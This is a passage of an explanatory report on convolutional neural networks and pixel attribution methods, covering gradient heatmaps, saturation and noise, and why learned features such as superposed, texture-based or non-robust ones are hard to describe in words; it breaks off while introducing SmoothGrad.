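# Explaining convolutional neural networks: pixel attribution and the difficulty of putting learned features into words

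## What a convolutional network computes and what attribution asks

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image and produces a number for each category on a fixed list. It does this by passing small pattern detectors over the image in many layers. These networks were the standard tool of computer vision for years, and they remain common in medical imaging and on small devices. People choose the categories and supply example images, but an automatic procedure sets the detectors, so nobody writes down which pattern each one picks out.

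Pixel attribution methods explain a single output of a convolutional network. Each method gives every pixel or region of the image a number for its contribution to that output. Software usually draws these numbers over the image as colours, producing a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

### Pixels, filters and feature maps

A digital picture is a grid that stores three whole numbers at each position, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue (Nielsen, *Image and Information*, 2016). A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore reaches the network as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, none of which marks where an object begins or ends.

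The basic operation on these numbers is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, together with a constant known as the bias. Then the filter moves one pixel along and the calculation repeats. Here is a small greyscale image of a bright vertical stripe, with a 3 × 3 filter beside it (take the bias as zero):

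$$
\text{image} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 9 & 9 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 9 & 9 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 9 & 9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{filter} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Over the three leftmost columns, each row contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, so the sum is 24. Moving the filter one step to the right gives 24 again, and the next step gives −24 because bright pixels now lie under the negative weights. The results, 24, 24 and −24, form a feature map, the grid of responses that one filter gives across the image. An image with more rows would give a map with more rows. High values in the map mark places where dark turns to light from left to right. That pattern is the filter's feature, and here it is easy to describe. In this report, "feature" means any pattern in the input that some part of a network responds to, whether or not people have a word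 for it.

Real filters work the same way on more numbers. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a 5 × 5 filter that slides over a 32 × 32 colour image. The filter has 75 weights, 25 for each of the three colours, and one bias, and it fits in 28 × 28 positions. Ten such filters need 760 adjustable numbers, while a single unit connected to every number in the image would need 3,072 weights. The filters need fewer because they use the same weights at every position. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give two reasons why this suits images. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and form local motifs, and a motif that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere.

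After the convolution, the network applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every number x with max(0, x). The feature map above becomes 24, 24, 0. Without some step of this kind, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it had. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in their Turing Award lecture *Deep Learning for AI*, say it was a surprise that ReLUs made deep networks easy to train. ReLUs also cause trouble for attribution, because wherever the input to a ReLU is below zero, a small change in that input doesn't affect the output.

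Pooling then shrinks the feature map. The operation, in the description given by *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), slides a window over the map and summarises each subregion, for instance by its average or its maximum. A common choice, according to Li and colleagues, is max pooling with a 2 × 2 window that moves two places at a time. On a small map of invented responses it works like this:

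$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 5 & 1 \\ 2 & 7 & 0 & 4 \\ 6 & 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 5 & 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix} 7 & 5 \\ 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The output would be 7 wherever the 7 was among the four positions in its window. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of an object but discards some information about the object's location.

The next layer's filters run over these feature maps instead of over pixels, so each response depends on a wider stretch of the original image, called its receptive field. With filters of width K and no pooling, a position in layer L has a receptive field 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. For 3 × 3 filters, this is 3 pixels after one layer, 5 after two and 21 after ten. A response could depend on the full width of a 224-pixel image only after 112 layers, which is one reason networks shrink their feature maps along the way. Late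 feature maps are therefore coarse, and a strong response at one position could have come from many different arrangements of the many pixels in its receptive field.

### Class scores and gradients

The last layers combine the final feature maps into one number for each category, the class score. LeCun and colleagues print the highest scores that a network gave to a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Samoyed received 16, papillon 5.7, Pomeranian 2.7 and white wolf 0.4. A further formula, the softmax, usually converts class scores into probabilities that add up to one:

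$$
p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}
$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class c. Every class appears in the denominator, so the probability of "Samoyed" can rise merely because the score for "papillon" has dropped. This is a good reason to explain the class score instead of the probability, as many attribution methods do.

Training sets the weights using a large collection of labelled images and an objective function, which measures the error between the network's scores and the desired ones. For each small batch of images, the procedure computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the error changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with new batches until the average error stops falling. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from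 the output back towards the input.

The same calculation also works for pixels. After training, one can hold the weights fixed and compute how fast a class score changes with each pixel value. This gradient, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ for pixel i, takes about as much computation as a single training step on one image, and several attribution methods begin with it.

### Features by design and features by training

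Before convolutional networks became the standard approach, engineers chose which features a vision system would use. Li and colleagues give the histogram of oriented gradients as an example. This method divides an image into regions of 8 × 8 pixels and sorts the edge directions in each region into nine bins. An image of 320 × 240 pixels becomes 40 × 30 × 9 = 10,800 numbers. An engineer can say what each number measures, such as the amount of near-vertical edge in the top left corner. If a classifier then takes a weighted sum of these numbers, a person could in principle use the weights to explain its output.

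Good features were hard to design. LeCun and colleagues point out that two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, against similar backgrounds, may look nearly alike. A useful feature must be insensitive to pose but sensitive to the small differences between the two animals. A convolutional network learns such features from raw pixels during training, along with the weights that combine them. Nielsen calls features that people engineer explicit and features that a network learns implicit.

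The change of method improved accuracy. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into a thousand classes, a convolutional network now known as AlexNet almost halved the error rate. Bengio and colleagues recall that computer vision researchers then quickly gave up hand-engineered approaches.

Some of the features these networks learn are familiar. Many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to edges at particular angles or to pairs of opposing colours. LeCun and colleagues describe a typical progression from edges to arrangements of edges and then to parts of familiar objects. This description is fair but rough, and Li and colleagues note that deeper layers are harder to visualise, even though they tend to pick up larger structures such as eyes and letters. Training only lowers the error, so no step in it favours features that match a human word.

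### Convolutional networks in 2026

Li and colleagues write that convolutional networks dominated the field from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that since 2021 "Transformers have taken over". A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and in every layer each patch can draw on information from every other patch, however far apart they are. Large systems that combine vision and language, such as Qwen3-VL, use encoders of this type, according to *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

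The gap between transformers and convolutional networks is small on plain image classification. Wang and colleagues compared models trained only on ImageNet-1k, a dataset with a thousand classes. With images of 384 × 384 pixels, their largest transformer reached 86.0% accuracy, while ConvNeXt-L, a modernised convolutional network, reached 85.5% with about half as much computation. Both are much more accurate than AlexNet, for which *MAPS* (2026) lists 56.5%.

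Where power, memory or data are scarce, convolution often has the advantage. Le, Le and Vo found in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) that lightweight convolutional networks dominate low-power microcontrollers. In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), Lin, Xue and colleagues trained 64 networks from scratch to find trees and judge their distance in computer-generated forest scenes. A convolutional network performed best, and three of the four plain vision transformers ended up labelling almost everything as tree, though some convolutional networks also did badly. The test covered only five separate scenes, and Lin and colleagues caution that the ranking might differ for networks already trained on other images.

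Methods that rely on convolutional feature maps do not carry over directly to a plain vision transformer. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes how researchers turned to the transformer's attention weights instead. Most of the methods in the following sections were developed on convolutional networks.

### Where, what and how

*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives a compact definition of attribution. Let an image $x$ consist of $p$ input values, and let the network assign it the class scores $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. An attribution method takes the network, the image and a chosen class $c$, and returns one relevance score for each input value:

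$$
A(S, x, c) = (R_1^c, R_2^c, \dots, R_p^c)
$$

For a colour image, the method or its user can merge the three scores at each position into one score per pixel. The heatmap depends on the chosen class, so the same photograph can have one heatmap for "Samoyed" and another for "white wolf".

Gradient heatmaps, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, Grad-CAM and occlusion all fit this definition, and differ in how they compute the numbers. The definition requires only one number per pixel, so a program that ignored the network and scored each pixel by its brightness would also fit. Molnar stresses that there is no ground truth to check an explanation against.

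A person who asks why a network called a photograph a bird may be asking one of three questions. The first is *where* the evidence lies, meaning which pixels affected the score. The second is *what* the evidence is, meaning which pattern in those pixels the network responded to. The third is *how* the evidence leads to the output, for example whether a pattern raises the score on its own or only in combination with another. A heatmap has the form of an answer to the first question. Nguyen and colleagues list the lack of an answer to the second as a limitation of saliency maps, because a highlighted region does not show whether the network responded to a bird's beak or just a bright area.

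In one of Molnar's examples, a convolutional network correctly classified a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl", with a probability of 50%. One attribution method highlighted some of the ingredients, including the eggs and the meat, and the area around the chopsticks. Another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Molnar suggests that the network may have relied on eggs together with chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, but the heatmaps do not show which. Even if they had agreed, they would have helped only with the location. A highlighted rim might matter for its curve, its colour or its contrast with the background, and the same pixels would be highlighted in each case.

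### A network with two pixels

Some of the difficulty remains even when nothing about the network is obscure. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network small enough to write on one line. It has two inputs, which one can think of as two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$
f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)
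$$

The network has one ReLU in the middle. The image to explain is (1, 1), with both pixels white. Some methods compare it with a reference image, called the baseline. Here the baseline is (0, 0), with both pixels black.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $1 - x_1 - x_2$ | After the ReLU | Output $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

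The output for the actual image is 1, and either white pixel alone would have given the same result. The network adds the brightness of the two pixels, up to a maximum of 1. Larger networks can behave similarly, for example if either of a dog's ears is enough to bring an internal response to its maximum.

The formula fully describes how the network computes its output, but it doesn't determine how much of that output to credit to each pixel. One person may want to know what slightly darkening one pixel would do. Another may want to divide the rise from 0 to 1 fairly between the two pixels. Both goals are reasonable, but methods designed for them will give different attributions for this network.

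## Why learned features are hard to put into words

In the two-pixel network, the only uncertainty was how to divide credit between the pixels. Networks trained on photographs add another difficulty, because someone who knows exactly which pixels raised a class score may still be unable to describe the pattern in them. This has several causes, some easier to remedy than others.

### Training ignores names

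Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a definition that shows what training for low error leaves out. Take a task with two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label:

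$$
\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,]
$$

In the simplified training objective that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, the only property of a feature that matters is how useful it is for predicting the class. A function that detects fur, ears or tails has no advantage over a weighted sum of four hundred scattered pixels that tracks the label equally closely.

In 2011, Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman presented a system for finding attributes that both separate image classes and can be named. Attributes are properties, such as "furry", that a person can check in an image. The attributes people suggest often fail to separate the classes, while a direction in the data that separates them well may have no name. The system looked for directions that would distinguish classes it still confused. It showed people images arranged along each direction and asked them to name what changed or say that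 they saw nothing nameable. The system needed these answers because nameability was a separate criterion from class separation. It learned from them to predict which further directions people would name, and it presented those first.

Ordinary training doesn't require features to be nameable, so a network can learn ones that have no name. This doesn't show that such features are common, because some useful features, such as edges and eyes, are easy to name.

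### Several patterns in one unit, one pattern across several units

Even a pattern that is easy to name can be hard to find if no single unit in the network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that some units respond to one clean pattern, while many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

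One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units, and the task depends on three patterns (whiskers, wheel rims and leaves), each either present or absent. This invented example shows how the layer could store them. The two units' responses are $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the last three columns are calculations in the next layer.

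| In the image | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Whiskers: max(0, $u_1 - u_2$) | Wheel rim: max(0, $u_2 - u_1$) | Leaf: max(0, $u_1 + u_2 - 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel rim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whiskers and wheel rim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to whiskers and to leaves, so neither name fits it. The layer represents a leaf only as a combination of both units. The next layer can still recover each pattern perfectly when only one is present. In the last row, whiskers and a wheel rim together give the same two numbers as a leaf, so the next layer gets the wrong answer. If cats seldom appear beside cars in the training images, this mistake adds little to the error, and the layer can represent a third pattern with only two units.

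Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct the features. When the features were usually all present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. At 90% it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Layers with hundreds of units have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

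Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, adds that polysemantic units do not by themselves prove superposition. A layer with two units and only two features would also have polysemantic units if one unit carried the sum of the features and the other their difference. The distinction matters for naming features because simple arithmetic recovers both features from their sum and difference, whereas superposition loses information whenever certain patterns occur together.

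### Texture, or local shape?

In an ordinary photograph, a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images in which the shape belonged to one category and the texture to another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted these images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

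When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50, and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Small surface patterns are enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network whose receptive field never exceeds 9 × 9 pixels, which is far too small to cover an object's outline. The correct class was among its five highest scores for 70.0% of the images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They then repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When the small-field network was trained and tested on these images, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of the conflict images, compared with 22% for one trained on the original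 images. The bias toward texture therefore depends heavily on the training images and is not built into convolution.

Later studies have questioned whether "texture" was the right word. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainting also filled the background with texture, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks scored higher on shape when the background texture was removed.

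Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by removing one kind of information at a time from normal photographs and measuring how much of the original accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces.

| Information removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ConvNeXtV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 97.9% | 79.5% | 92.5% |
| Overall shape, 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.9% |
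| Local shape, 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | 76.3% | 27.6% | 64.7% |

ResNet-50 stayed fairly accurate when images were smoothed or cut into large pieces and shuffled, but its accuracy collapsed when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts rather than its overall outline. The test has a weakness, because shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet, and smaller pieces create more of them. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

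Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a new test from images whose shapes and textures people recognise easily. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the original images, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. Kim and colleagues also asked people to identify the textures in the original images. Their agreement was only 0.29, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

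The finding that networks and people classify images differently has held up better than the description of the difference. A short contour that repeats across a surface could be called texture or local shape, and researchers still disagree about which term to use, even with the network, the images and years of experiments available to them.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Other features are hard to describe because people don't notice them. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person cannot see the change, but a network gives it the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such changes are meaningless noise or contain patterns that predict the class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new class for each training image, altered the pixels very slightly until the network assigned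 that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter experiment, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible patterns would call every dog in the test a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the invisible changes must have carried information about the real classes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the stricter one.

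Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They are useful in the sense defined above, but an adversary can reverse their agreement with the label by changing the image slightly. An explanation that shows only recognisable patterns would leave them out. It might be plausible (look sensible to a person) without being faithful (matching what the network uses).

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. With relabelled tissue images, the new network reached 59.2% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. With pneumonia images it reached 81.6%, against 50%. They also trained networks to withstand adversarial changes, which discourages the use of non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised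 it from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with blur, noise and other damage. A hospital that wants features people can recognise may therefore have to accept more errors on clean images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns deserve the name "features". As *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the objection, the patterns help networks that train on labels but lose their value under other ways of learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples merely exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases, and the relabelling experiment doesn't need every adversarial change to be informative. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers more hope for interpretation, arguing that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but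 belong to larger patterns that people recognise.

Superposition may also be involved. In the table of whiskers, wheel rims and leaves, responses of 0.6 in both units give a leaf value of 0.2, although either response alone would give a leaf value of zero. In a large network, an attacker could nudge hundreds of overlapping features by tiny amounts that add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. The evidence for ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, is indirect because nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a network of that kind. Sparse autoencoders, which separate overlapping features, worked better on versions of ResNet18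 that resist attacks. If Gorton and Lewis are right, some of the noise-like patterns are side effects of how networks store ordinary features, and people may still be able to name those features.

### Different images, same response

A network also discards information. Max pooling, for instance, drops some of the detail about an object's location, and no later layer can restore it. So there are always different images that produce the same response. A good dog classifier should ignore pose and lighting, as people do, but training doesn't ensure that it ignores only what people ignore.

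Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, devised a test. They took a photograph x and recorded the responses g(x) at one stage of a network. Then they started from an image x′ of random noise and, with the weights fixed, adjusted its pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$
\frac{\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert}{\lVert g(x) \rVert}
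$$

The result is called a model metamer, after the metamers of colour vision, which are physically different lights that look identical. Once the responses match closely at one stage, they match at all later stages, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same class. Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

Metamers from early stages resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. This held for all ten standard vision networks tested, and networks trained without labels did no better. Training on images with randomised textures didn't help either, so texture bias doesn't explain the effect. Training against adversarial changes helped considerably, although metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than photographs.

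Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, so many of the equivalences are peculiar to one trained network and not needed for the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading by showing that images that match several convolutional networks at once can look natural and recognisable. People might also have equivalences peculiar to each individual, but nobody can produce an individual person's metamers to check. Feather and colleagues doubt that people have them, because changes to training and design reduce such equivalences in networks, which suggests that a recognition system can do without them.

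Metamers are a reason not to rely on photographs alone when naming a feature. Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a late unit all show dogs' faces. The label "dog-face detector" may predict the unit's response to other photographs very well, but it would be incomplete if the unit responded just as strongly to images in which nobody can see a dog.

### Human skills without words

People also recognise things they cannot describe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

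Radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after half a second, even when no lesion is visible. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tried to teach this skill to 15 people without medical training. The participants judged 720 mammograms in each of nine sessions. After each mammogram, they learned whether they were right and whether the image was normal or abnormal, but never where to look, which is close to how a network learns from labels.

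Raat and colleagues measured performance with d′, which compares correct alarms with false ones:

$$
d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})
$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. The group's average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, which was not a statistically significant gain. Nine participants had improved during training, and their gain of 0.21 on the separate test was significant. This gain extended to mammograms without a visible lesion but had mostly disappeared seven to ten days later. The experiment is small, and the result depends on selecting the participants who improved during training, although Raat and colleagues checked that random answers sorted in the same way would not produce such a gain. In an earlier study by Jay Hegdé, which they cite, participants had unlimited time to view mammograms with obvious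 abnormalities and reached a d′ of about 2.5 after roughly 600 examples.

Chick sexing is the classic example of a skill that is hard to put into words. Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks on the first day, and professionals do this very quickly after long practice. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar showed that a short instruction can convey a good part of the skill. They told novices where to look and how to tell the sexes apart by whether the shape there was a bulge or was flat or hollow. The novices' accuracy on a set of photographs then rose from a little above chance to about the level of professionals. So a skill may seem impossible to describe only because nobody has found the right cue. The instruction covers only part of the skill, however, since reading it doesn't make anyone as fast as a professional with live chicks.

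A network is easier to study than a chick sexer in one respect, because researchers can inspect every weight and repeat a test thousands of times. But professional and novice chick sexers have the same kind of visual system, and words like "bulge" refer to the same thing for both. The metamer results are a reason to doubt that a person and a network have this much in common.

### How deep does the mismatch go?

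In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguishes this problem from company secrecy and a lack of technical training. Publishing the code and teaching everyone to read it would not solve it, because the learning procedure optimises over many dimensions at once, while people reason with a few meaningful parts. In one of her examples, a network reads handwritten digits. A person might divide the task into finding bars, loops and diagonal strokes, but the network's units do not divide it that way.

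Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes not knowing how a network computes from not knowing what it has learned from the data. In an ordinary scientific model, the modeller knows what each variable stands for. A network can predict successfully without concepts for what its variables represent, so scientists who use one to make a discovery may have to invent those concepts before they understand the discovery. The relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues and the metamers of Feather and colleagues support the claim that people may not know what a network has learned. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further possibility that images contain useful patterns that human eyesight or cognition is too limited to grasp.

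Olah and colleagues argue that many features make sense when isolated and studied closely. Their best example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, units that each respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Several kinds of evidence support this description. Photographs that strongly activate a detector contain such curves, and so do artificial images optimised to activate it. When the researchers rotated a drawn curve, one detector's response faded as another's grew. The weights show how each detector combines simpler lines and curves from earlier layers, and the group later set such weights by hand and obtained units that behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues add that curve detectors appear reliably across sophisticated vision models.

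Much of the evidence for the two views comes from different layers of the network. Curve detectors are in the earlier layers, where Feather and colleagues also found metamers that people could recognise. The unrecognisable metamers come from late layers, closer to the class score that a heatmap explains. On present evidence, Olah's view is well supported for early features, while Burrell's and Boge's view better describes the late layers of ordinarily trained networks. The gains from adversarial training suggest that even in late layers the mismatch depends partly on how people train networks and is not a fixed property of machine learning.

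The late layers do not settle the dispute, because people may be unable to name a unit for either of two reasons. The unit may respond to a pattern for which people have no concept, or it may mix several patterns that could each be named separately. Elhage and colleagues take the second possibility seriously but do not assume that it explains every case. They decline to define a feature as something people can understand, because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a real chemical regularity that no chemist has described.

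## Gradient heatmaps: which pixels the score is sensitive to

A heatmap needs only a number for each pixel, so no one has to name what a late layer has learned. The gradient of the class score provides that number with little computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned this gradient into a picture. The method is now often called vanilla gradient, and many later methods modify it.

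### From the class score to a picture

The method starts from a simple case in which the score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant b, with one weight per pixel in the list w. If one pixel has a weight of 5 and another a weight of 1, changing the first pixel's brightness moves the score five times as much as the same change to the second. The size of a pixel's weight is therefore a reasonable measure of its importance.

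A convolutional network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $x_0$ it behaves almost like one:

$$
S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}
$$

The weights are now the derivatives of the class score at $x_0$, so a different image has different weights.

To compute the gradient, the software first runs the image through the network and stores every response (the forward pass). It then chooses a class and works backwards from that class's score to the pixels. At a convolution, the derivative is multiplied by the filter's weights. At a ReLU, it passes through unchanged if the input was positive and becomes zero if negative, a rule that some later methods change. At max pooling, it passes only to the position that held the maximum.

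A colour image has three derivatives at each position. Simonyan and colleagues take their absolute values and keep the largest, so derivatives of −0.8 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue give the pixel a value of 0.8. The heatmap shows these values as brightness. Because the signs are dropped, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest dropping the sign because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can have derivatives of opposite sign, although both are balls.

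The gradient approximates how the score responds to very small changes in pixel values. If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, raising its value by 0.01 should raise the score by about 0.005. This estimate becomes exact only as the change shrinks towards zero, so even a step of 0.01 can be too large if the derivative changes along the way. The gradient also can't be used to predict the effect of painting the pixel black, because the network may behave quite differently that far from the original image.

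Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the darkest 30% as a sample of the background, and a segmentation program extended these regions by colour. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, the system had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although its network was trained without object locations. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. But the result also depended on the segmentation program, and locating an object doesn't show which evidence the network used.

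### Saturation

The two-pixel network shows that a gradient can be misleading about larger changes. Its output is the sum of the two pixel values, up to a maximum of 1. When both pixels are white, the sum is 2, so darkening either one slightly leaves the output at 1. Both derivatives are zero, so the heatmap is black. Yet the output would drop to 0 if both pixels were black, so together they account for the entire output.

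This is called saturation. The evidence has already pushed a response to its limit, so a little more or less makes no difference. The zero gradients are correct for small changes, but they don't mean that the pixels didn't matter. In a photograph, a dog's ears could be dark in the heatmap because they are such clear evidence that the network's response to them has reached its maximum.

Gradients can also change abruptly when the input barely changes. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs max(0, x − 10). Its derivative is 0 when x is 9.99 and 1 when x is 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. A large network has many such thresholds, and a small change to the image can cross many of them at once.

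### Why gradient maps look noisy

A typical gradient map is brighter around the object, but it also has bright pixels scattered over the image in no obvious pattern. To see where these come from, Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph in tiny steps. The last version looked the same as the first, and the network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly across the versions. They conjecture that much of the visible noise is meaningless and comes from such local fluctuations. Training pushes the scores towards the right answers but does not directly make the gradient smooth.

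A tiny ripple in the score can have a steep slope. A term $a \sin(mx)$ in the score never exceeds a, but its derivative reaches a × m. With a = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the term shifts the score by at most 0.001, while its derivative ranges from −10 to 10. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) uses this relation to explain why fine detail dominates gradient maps.

Some of the noise comes from the network's design. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced it largely to max pooling, which sends the gradient to only one position in each window. Fine-grained noise rose sharply at each max-pooling step of a ResNet-50. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so this part of the pattern cannot mark image features that the network has learned to use. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the noise.

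Filters that move two pixels at a time have a similar effect, as *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates on a blank image of 16 × 16 identical pixels. The filter is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

and the score is the sum of all its responses. In every 2 × 2 block, three pixels have a derivative of 1 and the fourth has −1. The map shows a regular grid although the image contains nothing at all. The grid correctly describes how the sum would respond to each pixel, but its shape comes entirely from the filter and the step size.

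Muzellec and colleagues then removed the finest detail from gradient maps, choosing a cut-off for each network and method. The filtered maps consistently scored better on tests that add or delete pixels in order of attribution and track the predicted probability.

The noise may also be faithful, meaning that the scattered pixels really matter to the network. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists this among the competing explanations. It is hard to dismiss because the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from patterns that people don't notice. The result for untrained networks shows only that some of the noise comes from the architecture.

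### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for every copy and averages the maps:

$$
\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)
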